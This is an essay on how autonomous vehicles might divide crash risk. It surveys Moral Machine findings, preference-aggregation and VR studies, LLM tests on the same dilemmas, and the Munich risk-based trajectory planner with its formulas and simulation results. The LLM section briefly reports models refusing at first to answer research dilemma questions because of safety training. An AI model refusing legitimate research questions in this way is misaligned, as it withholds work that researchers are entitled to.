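In the Moral Machine, the probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing older ones. Younger characters always faced older ones and one group had to die, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent. Their preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were stronger. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, or roughly 53 per cent against 47.

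These numbers depend partly on how the scenarios are weighted, so they are not exchange rates between lives. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues explain that giving equal weight to scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, would halve five of the effects, including the one for age, without any change in people's values.

The answers also varied by region, with the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each falling into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and fit characters more. Respondents from poorer countries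 with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to make its cars weigh age differently in some countries than in others.

### From answers to votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a procedure with four steps:

1. Many people compare pairs of crash outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors.
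2. Software learns a model of each voter. It describes every outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male doctors, and finds the weights that best explain the voter's choices. The weighted sum of the features is the outcome's utility for that voter.
3. The software averages the weights of all voters into one model.
4. In a crash, the car calculates the utility of each available outcome under the average model and picks the highest.

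The models in step 2 allow for some inconsistency. The probability that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is:

P(A over B) = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50 per cent and a difference of 1 into 84 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the average model exists, most common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest utility. The car therefore doesn't have to simulate an election in the moment before a crash.

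Suppose a car can either spare three adults and kill a child (A) or spare the child and kill the adults (B). In this made-up example, three voters each give a weight to every person spared, plus an extra weight if that person is a child.

| Voter | Weight per person | Extra weight for a child | Utility of A | Utility of B | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | A |
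| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | B |
| Average model | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A, but the average model picks B because the third voter feels so strongly about the child. If each voter's model is instead used separately, the probabilities for A are 88, 82 and 0.1 per cent, which average 57 per cent, so A would win.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model matched the result of a slower vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models were right, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen in the test cases. Each voter supplied only about 14 comparisons, too few to estimate 23 weights well.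 Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

The vote was intended as a last resort, for cases that neither engineering nor the law resolves. In Germany, the ban on using personal characteristics when lives are at stake would remove most of the model's 23 features, leaving little more than the number of victims, their species, whether they were in the car and whether they were crossing legally.

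### Values inferred from driving

People may choose differently when clicking on pictures than they would when driving. In 2017 Leon Sütfeld, Richard Gast, Peter König and Gordon Pipa published *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Their participants drove a virtual car towards two obstacles, which included people, animals and objects, and had to choose which one to hit.

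The researchers fitted several models to the choices, including simple ones that give each obstacle a single "value of life". A standard model of this kind predicts a choice from the difference between two values:

P(spare X rather than Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of X − value of Y))

If a child had a value of 2, an adult 1 and a dog −1, for example, drivers would spare the child rather than the adult 73 per cent of the time, and rather than the dog 95 per cent of the time. For ten kinds of obstacle, ten values would be enough to predict the choices for all 45 pairs.

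Sütfeld and his colleagues found that these one-dimensional models described people's behaviour well, and an engineer could easily put the models' values into a cost function. But predicting whom drivers will hit does not show that the drivers would defend their choices afterwards. Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent, which the researchers took as an argument for letting algorithms decide. This is a good reason to decide in advance, but a fixed braking rule also does that, and it doesn't require assigning a value to anyone.

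### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

People's moral judgements can also conflict with their interests as customers. They may want other people's cars to minimise harm but their own to protect its occupants. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported this conflict from six online studies in their 2016 paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Participants also disapproved of laws requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save a larger number of people, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law.

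The researchers warned that a law meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers would cause 100 deaths, self-driving cars that protect passengers 20, and self-driving cars that minimise deaths 18. If passenger-protecting cars make up 60 per cent of traffic and humans drive the rest, 52 people die. If a law requires cars that minimise deaths, and the automated share is only 40 per cent as a result, about 67 die. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on a large drop in sales. Survey answers about a hypothetical car are weak evidence of what people will buy, and robotaxi passengers do not choose the software at all.

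One response is to let owners decide. In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The knob could set how much weight a car's cost function gives its passenger relative to everyone else. On an egoistic setting, the car would impose a larger risk on a pedestrian to spare its passenger a smaller one.

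The knob has some appeal because it makes the choice visible and makes an identifiable person responsible for it. An owner could choose to accept more risk to protect strangers. But an egoistic setting imposes risk on people who never agreed to it, and the owner may not be the passenger.

Free choice could also leave everyone worse off. Suppose an egoistic setting lowers an owner's risk as a passenger by 1 unit, but everyone else's egoistic settings raise that owner's risk as a pedestrian by 3. Each owner is safer choosing egoism whatever the others do, but if they all choose it, each owner's total risk rises by 2 units. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for a mandatory setting because of this problem. The EU's approval rules already rule out egoistic settings, because a car may not give people outside it lower priority than those inside. Altruistic settings are easier to defend,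 at least for an adult travelling alone.

### Who answered, and what they could say

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and about 70 per cent were male. Most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, gender, income and education, and found little change except in the preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting assumes that the older women who visited the site, for example, think like those who did not. The researchers advise policymakers against treating the data as the final word.

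A larger problem is that visitors could not ask the car to ignore a characteristic. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants had only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it.

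In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could say just as accurately that the third option meant killing men and women indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

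Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most answers on gender and fitness clustered at the midpoint, while those on age still favoured the young. The clearest conflict was over social status, where visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. If so, visitors moved to equality on status despite that pull.

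The evidence against using gender or status is strong, but opinion on age is divided. About 77 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted young and old treated equally, compared with 61 per cent in the second.

### Whether equal treatment means a random choice

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) separates impartiality from the rule that settles the choice. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons, so an instruction to treat both parties equally does not determine which way a car should steer. That takes a further rule, such as choosing at random, staying on course, alternating between the two options or saving the larger number.

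They offered 102 people three of these rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status. Participants could also choose to save one particular person, such as the child or the doctor.

| Condition | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Staying on course | 76% |
| Random choice | 67% |
| Alternation | 61% |
| Gender dilemma | 90% |
| Status dilemma | 74% |
| Age dilemma | 41% |

Staying on course was the most popular rule, although the Moral Machine had found only a slight preference for it. People may give little weight to whether the car stays on course when they are also comparing a child with an adult or one victim with four, but still accept staying on course as a rule when they want to ignore who the victims are.

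Paulo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found support for random choice, but suspect that participants liked its impartiality more than the randomness itself. Their results fit that explanation. One advantage of a random choice is that it gives both people the same chance of being spared, whereas staying on course always harms the one who happens to be in the way. But when the groups differ in size, choosing at random leads to more deaths on average than always sparing the larger group. If a car must kill either one person or three, flipping a fair coin results in an average of two deaths instead of one.

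Choosing at random would also make the car less predictable to people trying to get out of its way, and would sometimes make it swerve for no safety reason. Staying on course while braking avoids both problems. But no single rule works in every case. Paulo and colleagues describe a car heading for a mother and child. Staying on course would kill both, swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. Choosing randomly between the two swerves would save one of them and still ignore age.

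### What a majority can justify

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if philosophers can't agree on the right principles, aggregating people's judgements is a reasonable substitute, and that much of the noise in individual answers cancels out. Awad and colleagues also favour attention to public opinion for practical reasons. People may refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the road if they reject how the cars decide whom to spare, and a car that kills a child under a policy of ignoring age will provoke a backlash.

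Averaging votes removes random mistakes but preserves biases that most voters share. For example, visitors favoured high-status characters but rejected that preference when they could state their view directly. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but few would conclude that cars should act on it. *Moral Machine* visitors never faced that choice because the designers left race out. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that this omission, made before anyone voted, is itself an ethical decision.

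A majority can also impose risks on people who have little say. Few of the visitors were elderly, yet elderly people would bear most of the added risk from a policy that favours the young. Bigman and Gray's results on gender show that the majority's view also depends on the options people are given. A government could have cited one group of participants to support cars that save women and the other to support cars that ignore gender.

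A majority preference is thus a poor justification for giving some people's lives less weight. It is a better reason for choosing among policies that are already defensible, such as staying on course and choosing at random between two people. Regulators can also use surveys to anticipate which policies they will have to explain. Awad and colleagues take a similar view of their own data, writing that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy".

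### Language models facing the same dilemmas

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations of large language models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. He calculated the nine effects for each model in the same way as for people, then measured the distance between the model's results and the human ones.

Larger models came closer to the human answers, but the distance shrank slowly with size. It was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size explained only about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and small models benefited most.

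Closeness to human answers is a doubtful measure of moral quality here. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions the use of such dilemmas as benchmarks, since a test of ethical decisions needs some way to determine which decision is ethical. Takemoto used the forced choices from 2018 as the standard, so a model with a perfect score would favour the young and people of high status. In a car in Germany, those choices would conflict with the ban on considering personal characteristics. Takemoto describes the measure as agreement with an aggregate, mostly Western set of preferences rather than with any universal moral standard.

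The models' answers also depend on how researchers ask. Takemoto gave every model the same prompts and noted that other prompts might change the numbers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the models often refused to answer at first because of their safety training. Refusing may be sensible for a chatbot, but a car whose brakes have failed will still hit something if its software refuses to choose.

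*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models' answers to trolley problems often changed with the language of the prompt. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning separately, using English and Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, about twice the effect of changing the question's language. The dilemmas came from everyday life, so the size of the shift may differ for crashes. Still, a manufacturer that tested a model only in English could miss a difference in how the model treats people elsewhere.

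Speed is another obstacle to using such models in a crash. Takemoto gave the reasoning models only half as many scenarios because they took longer to answer, and a car may have a second or less to respond. A language model could more plausibly help people compare policies before a car goes on the road, when they have time to check the model's reasons.

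## A motion planner from Munich that spreads risk by formula

A written formula is much quicker to apply than a language model. The fullest attempt to write a trade-off between people into open code comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, describes a planner that divides risk among the people near a car according to stated principles. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrected one formula and added weights from a survey.

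The planner repeats the same steps ten times a second, whether the car is overtaking a bicycle or about to hit someone, and has no separate mode for dilemmas.

### How the planner works out each person's risk

At the start of each cycle, the planner creates a set of candidate paths for the next two seconds by combining several sideways positions with several target speeds. One candidate might stay in the lane and slow down, while another moves half a metre to the left at constant speed.

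A neural network then predicts where the other road users will go, using their positions over the last two seconds and an image of the road layout. For each future moment, it gives a road user's most likely position and a probability distribution around it. The collision probability p is the share of that distribution that falls where the car would be.

Harm depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in velocity that a collision causes. For road user A in a collision with B, it is:

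Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

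The planner converts Δv into a harm value H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs to 6. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, one set for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The formula does not include age, sex or health.

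A person's risk at any moment is p × H, and the planner uses the highest value along the path:

R = max (p × H)

It takes the maximum because the risks at successive moments mostly concern the same possible collision, and adding them would count that collision many times.

Before scoring the paths, the planner applies a fixed limit, the maximum acceptable risk. It sets aside paths that exceed the limit, are physically impossible, or lead straight into a collision. It then weighs the risk of the remaining paths against travel time and comfort. If no paths remain, it ignores time and comfort and picks the path with the lowest risk, even if that risk exceeds the limit.

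Geisslinger demonstrates this with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a risk limit, the car overtakes because the lost time outweighs the risk in its calculation. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking.

### Four principles in one score

The risk part of the score combines four principles. For n road users with risks R₁ to R_n, the least-total-risk principle uses the average:

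J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n

Equal treatment uses the average gap between people's risks, taken over all pairs:

J_E = average of |R_i − R_j|

Protection of the worst-off uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer:

J_M = (largest H_i)^γ

The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks this term, which would otherwise swamp the others because it leaves out the usually tiny probabilities. Responsibility uses a number r_i, from 0 up to but not including 1, for each person's part in creating the danger:

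J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_nR_n

The planner adds these up with weights w, and a lower total is better:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first and last terms combine into (w_B / n) × Σ (1 − r_i) R_i, so the minus sign discounts the risk to people who are at fault rather than rewarding the car for endangering them. A pedestrian who runs a red light and has an r of 0.5 counts half as much as anyone else in the total, and nobody's risk drops out entirely.

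Geisslinger and colleagues combine principles because each one can produce very bad choices when used alone. A planner that followed only equal treatment, for example, would choose certain maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option puts both at equal risk.

Road users can bear responsibility for breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area that each road user could lawfully reach, and may assign them responsibility for a collision outside it. Drivers who hit the vehicle ahead also bear responsibility, and every motor vehicle gets a small amount that grows with its mass, because heavier vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The researchers did not set exact values for r.

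This is the weakest of the four principles in practice. The researchers admit that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and that the planner cannot tell which. A driver who appears to break a rule may be avoiding something the car's sensors cannot detect. A court can investigate the circumstances afterwards, but the planner would have to give someone's safety less weight immediately.

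### One choice scored several ways

Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist (path A) or move out towards oncoming traffic (path B). The numbers in the table are invented, and each risk is given as probability × harm.

| | Path A | Path B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.040 | 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015 | |
| Passenger's risk | 0.08 × 0.025 = 0.002 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030 | |
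| Total risk | 0.042 | 0.045 | A |
| Gap between the two | 0.038 | 0.015 | B |
| Largest individual risk | 0.040 | 0.030 | B |
| Largest harm | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |

Minimising total risk slightly favours path A. Equal treatment favours B, as would a rule that limits the largest individual risk. Protecting the worst-off favours A, even though A gives the cyclist more than twice the risk that B does, because the Munich formula for this principle counts only how severe the harm would be and ignores how likely it is. On B a collision is much less likely, but the car passes the cyclist faster and would do more harm if it hit them.

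The combined score depends on the weights and on γ. With the weights from Geisslinger's survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off) and nobody at fault, the planner picks A if γ is 9 and B if γ is 10. Geisslinger chose γ empirically, to bring the worst-off term into the same range as the others. In this case, that seemingly technical choice determines whether the cyclist or the passenger bears most of the risk.

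### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some came from recorded traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were invented to be dangerous. When all its principles were weighted equally, the planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much lower peak risks than a planner that minimised only the car's own risk. The car's peak risks were similar under both. A standard planner that ignored risk did worst for everyone.

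The dissertation repeated the test with the survey weights and reported the total harm from all simulated crashes. In the table, the figures for other vehicles are the figures for everyone outside the car minus those for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians, cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
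| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the car itself, but harm to other vehicles rose more, by 1.07 compared with 0.51 for the car. The combined planner therefore meets the German commission's condition of lowering everyone's risk when compared with the planner that ignores risk, which did worse for all three groups, but not when compared with the selfish one.

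The extra principles also achieved little. Minimising total risk alone gave almost the same result for pedestrians and cyclists as combining the principles, and slightly less harm overall. Protecting the worst-off, when used alone, was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk. The small differences should not carry much weight, because the gap of 0.33 between the combined and selfish totals is less than one crash with maximum harm to one person would add.

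Adding a fixed limit, a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000, to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the gain from replacing the selfish planner with the combined one. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) also found that lower limits can reduce risk. At a limit of one in a million, however, total harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the simulation caused this rise, because its other road users follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down or stops. Those fixed paths also kept both studies from testing the responsibility principle.

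Anyone can repeat the main experiment with the code in TUMFTM's public repository, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. According to the repository, a run takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. Geisslinger had not tried the planner in a real car. His prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per candidate path on one core of a laptop processor, so 100 paths would take 0.27 seconds, nearly three times the interval between plans. He expects to fix this by evaluating paths in parallel.

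### The statistical trolley problem

Geisslinger could hardly see a difference between the paths of the selfish and combined planners in individual scenarios. The difference in harm appeared only over many scenarios. This is the statistical trolley problem, in which small choices, such as how much room to leave on each side, determine who gets hurt over millions of trips.

Suppose a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry. In the middle of its lane, it has a 2 in 10 million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the lorry. If it moves 20 cm towards the lorry, the chances become 1 and 3 in 10 million. Nobody in the car would notice the shift, but a fleet that makes 100 million such passes a year would hit 10 cyclists instead of 20, and 30 lorries instead of 10. These numbers are invented, but any position the car takes, including the middle of the lane, has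 consequences of this kind.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes an example from a Google patent in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves away from the truck because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though no one had agreed to this. Goodall thinks the public might accept it if manufacturers openly explained how and why their software divides risk.

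A rule like "brake and stay in lane" doesn't help here, because there is no emergency and the question is where in the lane to drive. A fixed minimum passing distance could settle that, except when the road is too narrow to keep it on both sides.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash. They did much the same when they imagined themselves as the passenger. In the earlier surveys, by contrast, people wanted their own car to protect them, perhaps because a small added risk is easier to accept than certain death.

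The Munich planner could not follow these preferences. It calculates one risk per road user and has no information about how many people are in a vehicle, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver.

### Later planners

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objected to the Munich planner soon after it appeared. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The choice between paths A and B shows such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer in these cases, but the answer may not be a reasonable compromise.

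Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticize the Munich planner because it accounts for the car's uncertainty about other people's movements but not for their uncertainty about the car's. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, while the other driver does not know it is there. Tolksdorf's team built a planner that estimates both kinds of risk and ran it in three modes: egoistic (risk from the car's perspective), altruistic (risk from everyone else's) and collective (the average of the two).

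The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, most of them at T-junctions, and ran each one seven times to cover the three modes and different levels of uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode lowered the risk score for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic mode had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. In a merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when others could easily predict the car's movements and waited for a wider one when they could not.

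The point about uncertainty is an improvement. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula calculates a separate Δv for each party. They report risk scores rather than injuries, and a planner that minimises a score will tend to do well on it. They also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage.

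Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, instead of scoring a fixed set of paths. Their system, EthicAR, learns to choose a sideways position, a speed and a planning time, and conventional controllers then steer the car. Training follows this rule:

maximise expected driving reward, subject to expected total ethical cost ≤ η

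The ethical cost combines collision probability and harm, following the Munich formulation, and the designers set its limit, η. During training, the software penalizes ethical cost and increases the penalty while the system exceeds the limit. It also replays dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones, because dangerous moments are rare in real traffic.

Li and Okhrin trained and tested EthicAR on recorded traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. They report lower ethical risk than the methods they compared it with, without a loss of driving performance. The test was somewhat easier than real driving because the system received the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added, instead of having to predict them.

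This design leaves more discretion to the machine than the Munich one. The designers still define the cost function and set the limit, but the limit applies to the expected total cost over a drive. A system could therefore meet it by being very careful most of the time and imposing a high risk on one cyclist. The Munich limit applies to every path, which makes it easier to check after a crash.

### Who sets the weights

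Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend any weights. They want society to agree on them, and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose different ones. The survey weights came from 247 people, mostly young men and mostly German, who answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers. For 80.6 per cent of respondents, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers. For random answers, the figure was about 7 per cent. But respondents differed widely, and Geisslinger notes that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

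Some weights also have effects that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose two people face risks of 0.020 and 0.010 on one path, and a second path differs only by raising the safer person's risk to 0.015. The average risk rises by 0.0025, while the gap shrinks by 0.005. If total risk and equality have the same weight, the second path gets the better score, although it helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The paper's simulation used weights in that range.

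The survey weights avoid the problem for people who are not at fault. But if the safer person has an r above about 0.55, levelling down returns, and the formula favours endangering someone classed as responsible. The researchers designed the responsibility term to prevent this. Because the formula is public, a regulator could find this problem with a page of algebra, which is a strong argument for writing trade-offs down.

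### How errors in the harm estimate carry through

If the planner underestimates harm by a fifth, it also underestimates risk by a fifth. Path A had a lower total risk than path B, 0.042 against 0.045, so a planner minimising total risk would choose A. If the cyclist's true harm on both paths were just over 12 per cent higher than the estimate, B would have the lower total and A would be the wrong choice by the planner's own standard.

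Errors of that size are easy to imagine. The planner has to estimate the mass of other vehicles and has no information about their safety equipment. The crash records come from one country. The collision probabilities are also uncertain because they account only for uncertainty about where people will move, not for errors in the car's estimate of where they are now.

The harm scale also flattens at high speeds. It measures the chance of a serious injury or worse, and the researchers chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. Once a serious injury is almost certain, hitting a pedestrian even faster adds almost nothing to the score, although it makes death more likely. Their choice is understandable, but it means the formula gives little weight to braking harder in the worst crashes, when braking could still save a life.

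### Whether mass brings back forbidden distinctions

The planner uses one injury curve for all unprotected people, so the score does not account for differences in frailty, including those due to age. Age could still affect the score through body mass if a manufacturer estimated each pedestrian's mass, but the effect would be small. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h changes a 25 kg child's velocity by 49 km/h and an 80 kg adult's by 47 km/h.

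Vehicle mass matters more. If the same car hits a stationary 900 kg car at 50 km/h, the struck car's velocity changes by 31 km/h and the striking car's by 19 km/h. If the struck car weighs 2,200 kg, its velocity changes by 20 km/h and the striking car's by 30 km/h. A planner that considered only its own occupants would therefore hit the lighter car. Goodall warns of a similar effect when a car keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles. Over time, more of its crashes would be with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. Rules on personal characteristics don't forbid this, because the calculation doesn't include wealth.

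The responsibility principle has the opposite effect, giving people in heavier vehicles slightly less protection. That may be fair to someone who chose to drive a large car through a city, but it is much harder to defend for bus passengers, who have reduced the danger to others by leaving their cars at home.

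## What robotaxis and production cars do when a crash is near

The Munich planner's code is public, but the planner has only driven in simulations. Cars that carry passengers every day are harder to examine because manufacturers publish little of the software that picks a path. Waymo, Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Mobileye, which supplies driving software to many carmakers, have each described parts of how their systems behave in an emergency. None of these descriptions shows a car choosing between two people because of who they are. Some rank kinds of collision, but none gives the full formula or training data that would determine which of two people a car hits.

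### Automatic emergency braking

Many cars on sale today already have a simple emergency policy. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to track what is ahead, and estimates how long remains before a collision:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary car 25 m ahead will hit it in 1.8 seconds unless it slows or turns. An automatic emergency braking system usually warns the driver first. If the driver does nothing, it brakes once the remaining time falls below a threshold, which is close to a fixed rule. Basic versions don't steer, so they reduce the danger on the path the driver is already on and don't send the car towards anyone else.

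Such a rule can still treat types of road user differently. NHTSA's 2024 standard required automatic braking at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, but only up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. At 60 mph, a car could therefore meet the standard if it braked for a stopped lorry but not for a pedestrian. The limits probably differ because pedestrians are smaller and harder to identify from far away, but people outside vehicles still get less protection.

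### Mobileye's safe distances

Mobileye's engineers want the car to keep enough distance that it rarely needs emergency braking. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published the company's rules in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Berk (2024) restates them plainly in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

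The first rule has a formula for the gap a car must keep from the one ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at rate a until it responds, then brakes at b_min, the lowest braking rate the designers assume. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

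Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be 40 m if b_min is 4 m/s², but only 22 m if it is 6 m/s². Engineers have to choose between such values. A long gap protects the people in front but slows traffic and invites other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that this trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles".

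He also said that carmakers could tune the software so that a sports car drives more aggressively than a minivan. Such tuning would be a mild version of the "ethical knob", because pedestrians and other drivers would bear part of the added risk.

In the street scene with the pedestrian and the cyclist, the fifth rule doesn't require the car to swerve, because swerving could cause a second crash. But if the brakes have failed and the car would hit someone on every path, the five rules don't determine what it should do. They mainly establish which road user behaved improperly, and a car that isn't to blame may still have to hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz says the company's simulations produced no accidents when every driver followed the rules, but that result doesn't cover children who run into the road.

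### Mercedes-Benz and the person in the car

Shalev-Shwartz thinks a car should treat its owner, its passengers and people in other cars the same. Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, seemed to disagree in October 2016, when he told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving one person, it should "save the one in the car". Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the remark and the company's response.

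Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that von Hugo argued a car could be sacrificed to spare people without anyone knowing what would happen to them next, so it should protect those whose fate it could control. This is a better argument than loyalty to customers, but it is weak in a town, because the occupants have seat belts, airbags and a steel shell and will often survive a crash that would kill a pedestrian.

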